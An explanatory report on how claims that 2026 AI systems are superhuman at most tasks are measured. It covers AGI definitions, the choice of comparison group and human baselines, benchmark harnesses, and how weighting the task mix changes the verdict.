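# Are AI systems in 2026 superhuman across most tasks? How the claim is measured and why the answer depends on the task mix

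## What the claim says and what it leaves open

Superhuman performance means scoring above a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Machines have long done this on single tasks. Pocket calculators multiply faster than anyone, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a chess match against world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2026 a much broader claim became common, that AI systems now do better than people at most tasks, or at least most mental tasks. Prominent people at the companies that build these systems, and at the company that sells the chips, made versions of this claim in public. Researchers who tried the same systems on ordinary paid work often reached a different conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because most people making the claim didn't specify which tasks they meant or which people they were comparing the systems with.

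### The statements of 2026

In July 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted that superhuman intelligence is here. Achiam and Jaffee (2026) discussed the same idea in early August in the podcast episode *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*. According to the episode's more cautious summary, society "may have already crossed the threshold" into an era of AGI without quite noticing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in which tasks they include and which people they compare the system with, and these differences greatly affect whether a system qualifies.

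OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His other remarks to reporters were less definite. When discussing when AGI arrived, he said, "I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he would "leave it up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualifies, and then added, "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a phrase Siegler quotes from the coverage in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In an interview recorded before the launch,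 Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, who had just called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and had put $30 billion into the company in February. The article also points out that none of this makes the statement false.

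Huang had made the same announcement in March, in response to a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026), before noting that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. The September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, and it did not offer another test.

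A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined the two September statements and concluded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra with tests that other researchers had proposed. The Next Web disagrees slightly about Brockman, reading him as relying on OpenAI's own phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the phrase contains no test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shortly before called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while allowing that it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

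### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model is a trained neural network that takes in text, images or other data and outputs a prediction, usually as more text. By itself, a model cannot click a button. An agent is a model that other software runs in a loop. The software shows the model the state of a screen, the model's output names an action, such as clicking or typing in a particular place, and the software carries out the action and shows the model the result. The loop repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. OpenAI presents Astra largely as an agent of this kind. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) lists the jobs OpenAI advertises for it, which include filling in web forms, updating customer records, manipulating spreadsheets and troubleshooting software.

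The harness is the software around the model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It can change the results enormously. The clearest case from the Astra launch is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) from a foundation called ARC Prize. It puts an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment with no written instructions, and the agent has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Franzen adds that in August Nvidia had reported 100% on the public part of the benchmark using an elaborate harness of its own, when conventional runs of leading models scored far lower.

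Neither percentage is yet a comparison with people. That requires a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. On a subset of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show how the two models compare with each other, but not with an office worker, who might score 50% or 95% on the same tasks. ARC Prize did collect a human baseline, by recording how many actions people needed on each level. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

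### One task, most tasks, and superintelligence

People who argue about "superhuman AI" are often arguing about claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a machine beats people at one task, as Deep Blue did at chess decades ago without having general intelligence. This report examines a stronger claim, that AI beats people at most tasks. The strongest is that AI has reached superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

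Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is stricter than "most tasks" because it requires a large margin over people, and requires it nearly everywhere. A system that was slightly better than people at 51 tasks out of 100 and hopeless at the other 49 would be superhuman at most tasks but would not meet his definition. People in the industry still speak of superintelligence as something yet to come. In November 2026, two months after Huang's post, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang warned that it was coming soon and described it as "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

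Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A calculator far exceeds people at a very narrow set of tasks, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. On this view, "AGI" originally referred to breadth and only recently came to imply exceeding people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas also thinks AGI in the older sense arrived several years ago, with language models that could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do.

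So where does AGI sit among the three sizes of claim? It depends on whose definition one picks up:

- Early AGI researchers, as Fortune (2025) recounts, meant a system that could "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". The article immediately raises the obvious problem of who counts as competent. Later versions replaced the competent human with an expert.
- A definition from 1997, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces to the field of international security, required systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.
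- OpenAI's charter of 2018 describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Google DeepMind in 2023 declined to draw one line and proposed five levels, the lowest of which matches unskilled people.
- A widely cited recent definition, which Roytburg quotes, sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

Most of these definitions require AI to match people, but the charter's requires AI to outperform them at "most" paid work. Anyone who declares AGI by the charter is therefore making the "most tasks" claim about paid work. The competent-human definition sets a lower level of performance but requires it on "any" task, which is a harder condition than "most". Applying a definition can also change which people AI is compared with. In Roytburg's account, the critic Gary Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage drew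 up ten tasks to make the well-educated adult standard concrete, and one of them is writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do.

### Six blanks

In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to the phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked about environments, conditions, tools and memory. Put in order, and with two additions about how to count, her questions come to six. The claim "AI is superhuman at most tasks" is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone answers all six.

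1. **Which system?** A full answer names the model, its version and its harness, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. "AI" in general is slippery here, because it invites people to pool the best results of many systems. Days after the Astra launch, for instance, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model produced it. Astra only formalised and verified the result, so the discovery does not belong on Astra's record.

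2. **Which people?** Typical adults, people who do the job for a living, and the best in the world give three very different bars.

3. **Which tasks?** OpenAI's charter looks at economically valuable work. Johnson objects that wages, regulation and institutions decide what falls under that heading, and that it passes over care and ethical judgement. A list of all cognitive tasks would be a different list, and a list that included plumbing would be different again.

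4. **What weights?** Somebody has to decide whether each task counts once, or counts by the hours people spend on it, or by what employers pay for it. The same scores can yield opposite verdicts under different weights.

5. **What scoring rule?** Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, told Musser that Astra does nothing Goertzel could not do alone, only faster. Score that by quality and Astra has not beaten Goertzel. Score it by the clock and it has. Brockman's remark at the briefing that Astra gets through spreadsheets and forms "often at superhuman speed", which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes, is likewise a claim about the clock.

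6. **What budget?** This covers time, money, tools and help from other people, for both sides. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, so a one-hour limit could hurt one model far more than the other. A person with a search engine is likewise a different competitor from a person without one.

### A true claim and a false one

Filling in the six blanks for systems that people were using in 2026 can produce a true claim or a false one. For example, it is true that Astra needs fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but false that GPT-5.6 is better than a computer's owner at moving the owner's playlists from one music service to another without help.

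| Blank | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, in at least one of the harnesses ARC Prize used | GPT-5.6, working as an agent |
| People | The median of ARC Prize's human baseline | The owner of the playlists |
| Tasks | Levels of ARC-AGI-3 | Moving old iTunes playlists to Spotify |
| Weights | Each level counts once | One task, which carries all the weight |
| Scoring rule | Fewer actions wins the level | Getting the job done |
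| Budget | No written instructions; computing cost ignored | No help from anyone |

The first claim is true, since the 96% figure is well above what it requires, but the claim is narrow. The AGI Society does not say which harness produced the figure, and counting actions ignores how much computing each action used. The figure also does not establish whether the claim would hold against the best person ARC Prize tested, rather than the median person.

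The evidence against the second claim is a single trial, which Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, described to Roytburg. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move the playlists, and it finished the job, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. One trial is weak evidence about computer work in general, and OpenAI had already released a stronger model by the time the story ran, but the trial is enough for a claim this small. If the last row of the table allowed three hours of supervision, GPT-5.6 would pass, which would bring it level with an owner who could have moved the playlists alone.

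## Better than which people?

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has listed definitions of AGI, including two from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind that don't specify which humans they mean. This matters because the same work can rank near the top against one group of people and at the bottom against another.

### From a random adult to a firm

For tasks that take training, the easiest comparison for an AI system is with an adult picked at random. Most adults have never drafted a contract or read an X-ray, so a system beats them by producing anything usable. At things nearly everyone does daily, such as recognising a friend's voice, a random adult is about as good as anyone, so the choice of comparison group matters mainly for specialised tasks.

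Adults with a secondary education are a slightly harder group to outperform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least that much schooling. The "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is a roughly similar standard. Finishing school helps people with arithmetic and reading comprehension but very little with drafting contracts.

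A model has to perform much better to beat practitioners, the people who do the job for a living, than to beat non-specialists. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Non-specialists score about 35% on it and experts about 90% in their own fields, according to One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4. A model that scored 60% would be far above the non-specialists and far below the experts. The essay also distinguishes beating the average expert at one task from beating that expert at every task in the job, which is a much bigger claim.

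Deep Blue beat the best human chess player. Outside games, it is often unclear who the best person is, so testers compare systems with whoever they can recruit. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, outscored three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. That puts it above well over 99% of adults, since very few are radiologists, but a comparison with four radiologists can't show how it would have done against the best in the world.

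Teams and firms are harder still to beat. In 2019 an OpenAI system beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game played by teams of five, though with a restricted choice of characters. In office work, a firm mostly adds breadth and checking to what an individual can do. For example, a law firm can put a tax specialist on one clause and have a partner read the whole document. The 90% on MMLU is already a team score in a sense, because it describes specialists who each answer questions in their own subject.

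### A contract in Norwegian

Suppose that 10,000 people (an invented number) draft contracts in Norwegian for a living. An AI system drafts them slightly worse than the weakest of the 10,000 and better than everyone else. The world has roughly 6 billion adults, so the system beats 99.9998% of them. It also beats 99.8% of the about 4.5 million adults living in Norway. These percentages wouldn't matter to a company that needs a contract, because it would hire only from the 10,000 practitioners, and the system beats none of them.

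The same thing could happen across a whole economy. Imagine 100 specialised jobs, each consisting of one task and each done by 1% of adults. In every job, the system ranks just below the practitioners and above everyone else. It then beats 99% of adults at every task. Each adult loses to it at 99 of the 100 tasks but beats it at their own job. The system is therefore "better than most people at most tasks" but never "better than practitioners at their own tasks". The first claim is much easier to meet because it also compares the system with people who never learned the job.

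Real results shift in the same way, though by less. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. A later analysis, which One Useful Thing describes, put it at the 69th percentile of all test takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The same score ranks lower in the second comparison only because that comparison leaves out the people who failed.

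### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's five Levels of AGI include the comparison group in their definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank systems by percentile, and above the lowest level they compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. They also classify systems by breadth. A narrow system reaches a level on a clearly scoped set of tasks, while a general one reaches it on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The ratings below date from September 2023.

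| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
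| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Under this rule the Norwegian system drops to Level 1 if the relevant skill is drafting contracts. If the skill is only writing Norwegian, the comparison again includes millions of people who have never drafted a contract, and the system is at Level 4. So "skilled" needs defining, as "humans" did. The English example suggests the more lenient reading, since most fluent adults don't write for a living. Morris and colleagues also break the rule once themselves. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with everybody, including people who can't draw.

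The breadth requirement is even vaguer. A system earns a level by performing at least that well on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues decline to say how many that is. They expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to classifying systems as simply narrow or general, and propose five levels for generality as well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their criticism.

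Morris and colleagues think the Competent level fits many existing definitions of AGI, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional. That is a strict reading of "outperform humans", since a system at the 60th percentile of practitioners would also outperform humans in the ordinary sense. On that reading, anyone who declares AGI by the charter is claiming that a system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.

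The scheme has changed a little since 2023. Level 4 used to have the name "Virtuoso". More substantially, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, now treat a level as the floor of a system's general ability, with stronger abilities rising above it in places. They also allow either of two baselines, a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and express a model's score as its distance from the human average in standard deviations:

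z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 out of 15 on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5 (z = 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points (z = −1.02). But the two averages come from very different groups. AIME entrants are school students who did well in an earlier round, and the paper counts them as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 participants were ordinary adults. If the AIME average had also come from ordinary adults, the model's lead in mathematics would have looked far larger.

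### How a human baseline goes wrong

In principle, testers can make a human baseline by recruiting people from the chosen group and giving them the model's test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It says a developer should describe the people and how they were recruited, give their scores, list any differences from the AI's test, and explain how the testers drew out people's performance, including the time, tools and incentives provided. A developer with no human baseline should say why and offer another comparison. Citing a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues say that reports often claim a model scored "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

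Many papers fall well short of this standard. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it was based on. Only one paper stated a time limit. The original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell.

The number of people tested matters a good deal. If 7 people out of 10 solve a task, the estimated success rate is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10), or about 14 points. The true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 90%, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time might be better or worse than the population those 10 people represent. With 100 people and the same success rate, the standard error falls below 5 points, and the model is fairly clearly better.

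Recruitment can skew a human baseline of any size. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) takes its human solving times from the five fastest people on each puzzle at Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Those five are the extreme top of a group that was already keen on such puzzles. The puzzles appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, when AI tools were widely available, so some of the fastest times may have come from people working with AI.

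A human baseline also depends on how hard the participants try. People paid a flat fee have a reason to hurry, and a baseline from people who hurried is too low. Kang and colleagues used eight attention checks in their experiment and kept only people who failed at most two. Of their 100 online participants, 84 passed all eight. In a follow-up study, they excluded one of 34 people for clicking through without trying.

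That experiment measured how much the testing conditions alone can change a human score. Participants answered two-choice questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. The image stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant wanted, and the question appeared either before or after the image.

| Time with the image | Question only after the image | Question before the image as well |
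|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% correct | 68.7% correct |
| As long as wanted | 75.8% correct | 81.0% correct |

Thirteen of the 20 models in the study beat people in the hardest condition, but only six did in the easiest. Few testers would use human performance after an 80-millisecond glimpse as the standard for a model, so the drop from thirteen to six overstates the problem in everyday testing. The five-point gap in the bottom row is more troubling because a tester could easily choose either of those conditions without thinking to report which.

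Equipment can matter even more. V* tests the ability to find small details in large photographs, and its published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best on a sample of the same questions. They saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, which probably explains much of the difference. A model that scored 80% would be far below the first human score but well above the second.

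An AI and the people it is compared with may be scored the same way but work under different rules. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI's results with official scores from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, while the AI had one response per run. It is hard to say which side this difference favoured.

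Burnell and colleagues would give people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle which tools to allow. Morris and colleagues point out that the informative comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, since the car would replace that driver. By the same reasoning, the relevant practitioner in 2026 is often someone who already uses AI and is therefore harder to beat.

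### Beyond the best human

Even a good baseline depends on people being able to recognise a better answer. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that this fails near the top of human ability. From 1970 until the late 1990s, testers could have judged a chess program by asking grandmasters to grade its moves. The method would then have become less reliable, because grandmasters did not always choose the moves that won games. Ten years later, the engines were better than any human grader.

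Chess has a way out, because engines can play one another. The Elo rating system turns the results into numbers. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The best human player has a rating of around 2,840 and the best engines are at around 3,700. A gap of 860 points means the engine should take more than 99% of the points. Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so the gap is approximate, but nobody has to understand an engine's moves to see that it wins.

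Most fields have no such contest. Manheim imagines an AI that spots a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The answer key comes from doctors, so the AI's score goes down. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, somebody could discover that the AI was right, but only by going back to check. Treatments are harder to check, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them and nobody would learn whether it would have worked.

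Manheim concludes that when systems become superhuman in most domains, meaning far better than the top humans, we won't know it. That seems too strong for fields where the right answer eventually becomes known, and Manheim makes an exception for mathematics, where people can check a proof they couldn't have found. The argument is persuasive for medical treatment and for advice generally. It also means that an answer key written by people can make a system look worse than it is.

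### Fifty calculations in physics

This happened in an October 2026 test of theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 50 research problems from specialists, none with a publicly available answer as far as they knew. Contributors commonly took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough that the old answer didn't help. One problem adapts a calculation about black strings, relatives of black holes, from five-dimensional spacetime to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to do this, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other qualified experts would have needed several days before modern AI agents. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to get a new result that is sometimes publishable but never a breakthrough.

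Five AI agents worked through the set without hints, once with web search and once without. The grading covered only the final answers, which were mostly numbers too specific to guess.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
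| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent had a single run in each condition, so small differences mean little. With web search, Astra cost under $3 per problem on average and failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem required an equation that would produce a given curve, and it involved some play on the question's wording. Without the web, Astra missed three more problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible. This small drop is surprising because many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the literature.

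At first the researchers marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra had been correct each time. If they had trusted the answer key, they would have published a lower score for Astra because of the experts' mistakes. They could catch these mistakes because physicists can redo a calculation line by line. But they rechecked only the answers where Astra and an expert disagreed, so a mistake that both made would have passed as correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks also found broken evaluations, and found that top models were close to the maximum score.

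Chandra and colleagues write that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But no group of physicists sat the test, so it has no strict human baseline, only the contributors' solutions and estimates of how long the work would take. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra therefore beats every individual on the whole set almost by default, much as the imaginary system beat nearly everyone at Norwegian contracts. The contributors as a group are a more serious comparison, similar to the team of specialists behind the 90% on MMLU. They made several errors that nobody had caught before the test, while Astra with web access missed one problem. But they were writing an answer key, not competing, and some had used AI to help solve their own problems.

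The comparison also covers only one part of a physicist's job. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a worthwhile question about it. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard.

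## How the mix of tasks decides the answer

Whether Astra is better than physicists at most of physics depends on how much of physics is calculation. Any claim about "most tasks" similarly depends on a task mix, which is a set of tasks with weights that add up to 100%. People who leave out the weights are usually counting every task equally, often without noticing that this is a choice.

### Two meanings of "most"

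After choosing a task mix and a comparison group, an evaluator measures the AI's win rate on each task, which is the share of comparisons the AI wins against members of that group. The evaluator then needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the win rates into one number. Two simple rules fit the phrase "superhuman at most tasks". Here, w is a task's weight and p is the AI's win rate on it.

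- Share of tasks won: add up w over the tasks where p is above ½. The claim is true if the total is above ½.
- Average win rate: add up w × p over all the tasks. The claim is true if the total is above ½.

The average win rate is the chance that the AI beats a randomly drawn opponent from the comparison group on a task drawn at random according to the weights. The share of tasks won doesn't depend on margins, so a task the AI wins 51% of the time counts as much as one it always wins.

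The two rules can disagree in either direction. An AI that wins 51% of the time on 60% of the tasks, and 10% of the time on the rest, is ahead on most tasks but averages a 35% win rate. An AI that always wins on 20% of the tasks, and wins 45% of the time on the rest, is behind on most tasks but averages 56%. The rules are certain to agree only when the average win rate is above 75% or below 25%. Stricter rules, which penalise weak areas, can give different answers from both.

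### One system, three mixes

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system faces four groups of tasks and has the same win rate on every task within a group. The last three columns give the weights in three different mixes.

| Group of tasks | AI's win rate | Exam-heavy mix | Office mix | Whole-economy mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 95% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Checkable code and data work | 80% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
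| Open-ended professional deliverables | 30% | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Physical or in-person work | 5% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Average win rate** | | **82.5%** | **52%** | **26%** |
| **Share of tasks won** | | **90%** | **40%** | **15%** |

For the office mix, the average is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.5225.

The system is identical in all three mixes. It is superhuman at most tasks in the exam-heavy mix but not in the whole-economy mix, whichever rule one uses. In the office mix, the answer depends on the rule. The AI is ahead on only 40% of the tasks, but its average is 52% because it wins those tasks by large margins. Both figures are accurate, but people could use them to support opposite conclusions.

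With only two groups of tasks, a short formula gives the weight at which the average crosses one half. If the AI's win rate is a on its strong group and b on its weak group, the break-even weight for the strong group is

(½ − b) ÷ (a − b)

With win rates of 0.9 on the strong group and 0.2 on the weak group, the break-even weight for the strong group is 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7, or about 43%. Two people who agree on every test result will still reach different verdicts if one thinks the strong group makes up half of the work and the other thinks a third. If the weak win rate rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the break-even weight would fall to a third.

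The answer is "yes" for every possible mix only if the AI leads in every group of tasks. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so if the lowest win rate is above half, the average is too. If the AI trails in even one group, a mix that puts nearly all its weight on that group gives a "no", and if it trails in every group, every mix does. Even a lead in every group may not be enough, because a group can hide large differences between its tasks. A 60% win rate on legal work might combine 90% on research with 30% on negotiation, and a mix with enough negotiation would reverse the answer.

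### What counts as one task

Even when every task has equal weight, the result depends on how finely researchers divide the work. Suppose a list has ten tasks and the AI leads on four of them, one of which is programming. Another researcher splits programming into writing new code, fixing bugs, writing tests and moving databases, and the AI leads on all four. Its share rises from 40% to 54%, or 7 tasks out of 13, although neither the AI nor the work has changed.

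Weighting by hours removes much of this problem, because the hours spent on the four parts add up to the hours spent on programming. The average win rate then stays the same however finely anyone divides the work. The share of tasks won can still change, which is a good reason to prefer the average. In the office mix, suppose that half of the open-ended deliverables are reports, on which the AI wins 55% of the time, and half are strategy papers, on which it wins 5%. Counting the two separately leaves the group's win rate at 30% and the overall average at 52%, but it raises the share of the mix on which the AI leads from 40% to 70%.

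Real lists of tasks also vary a lot. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, onto O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and what people do in them. They used a language model for the mapping, and people checked a sample of 90 tasks. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the catalogue when work was divided by occupational area and 85.4% when it was divided by skill. A benchmark task about accounting belongs to one occupational area but may use several skills, such as getting information and analysing data, that nearly every job needs.

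Those percentages match 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills. Dividing the job families into individual occupations would probably lower the first figure. Coverage also measures only which areas the benchmarks include, and an AI may fail the tasks in those areas. But a count of the tasks an AI does better than people would also depend on how the catalogue divides work.

Definitions of AGI have the same problem. According to *Defining AI Agents*, an agent reaches the fourth of five levels on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality if it operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains. Whether an agent meets that standard depends on which domains are listed.

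### Choosing the weights

Besides counting each task once, people weight tasks by hours, wages, importance or how often people use AI for them.

Weighting tasks by hours can greatly change how much of a job AI appears to cover. In its January report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, compared two measures of AI's effect on jobs. The first is the share of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. The second also accounts for how often workers do each task, how long it takes and how often Claude succeeds. Anthropic found that, on the second measure, AI affects data entry keyers and radiologists much more than the first suggests, and teachers and software developers less. According to SaaStr, a site for software businesses, Claude covers only two of a data entry keyer's nine tasks (22%), but those two take up more than half of the working hours.

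Wage weights multiply working time by pay. They suit the definition in OpenAI's charter, but they make a manager's hour count for more than a care worker's and give unpaid work no weight. Benchmarks are a poor guide to work weighted this way. Management is among the most valuable areas of the economy, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped. Legal work, which they estimate is 70% digital, accounts for 0.3%.

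The importance of a task is a matter of judgement. O\*NET rates how much each activity matters in each job, and Wang and colleagues multiplied these ratings by the number of people employed. Most benchmark tasks use two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by importance. Dealing with other people matters in most jobs but hardly appears in the benchmarks. A task's importance can also differ sharply from the hours spent on it. For example, a pilot must be able to land a plane with a failed engine but may never have to do it.

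Weighting by frequency of use counts each task according to how often people give it to an AI. This weighting is biased because people tend to give an AI the jobs they expect it to do well. Computer and mathematical work makes up 7.6% of US employment by Wang and colleagues' count. In November 2025 it made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and 46% of traffic through Anthropic's API, which lets a customer's software call the model. The table applies these weights to two invented win rates, 80% on computer and mathematical work and 30% on everything else.

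| Source of the weights | Weight on computer and mathematical work | AI's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| US employment | 7.6% | 34% |
| Claude.ai conversations, November 2025 | 34% | 47% |
| Claude.ai conversations, March 2025 | 40% | 50% |
| API traffic, November 2025 | 46% | 53% |

The break-even weight for these win rates is 40%, so an AI that lost to people on average across the economy would beat them on average across Anthropic's API traffic. The weights also change over time, so a claim weighted by use could become true or false in a few months without any change in the model. The news site The Decoder reported that by February 2026 the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, and personal requests had risen from 35% to 42%.

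It makes sense to weight tasks by hours or wages when the claim is about doing people's jobs. Frequency of use is a better weight when the claim is about how well AI serves its current users. Neither approach helps much with a claim about "most cognitive tasks" in general.

### Weights from mathematics

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that don't depend on human choices. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe an agent that takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. Chess fits this description, and so does a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Legg and Hutter consider every environment whose behaviour a computer program could simulate, and define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum over all of them:

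universal intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 100%. They gave simpler environments more weight because intelligent agents favour simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

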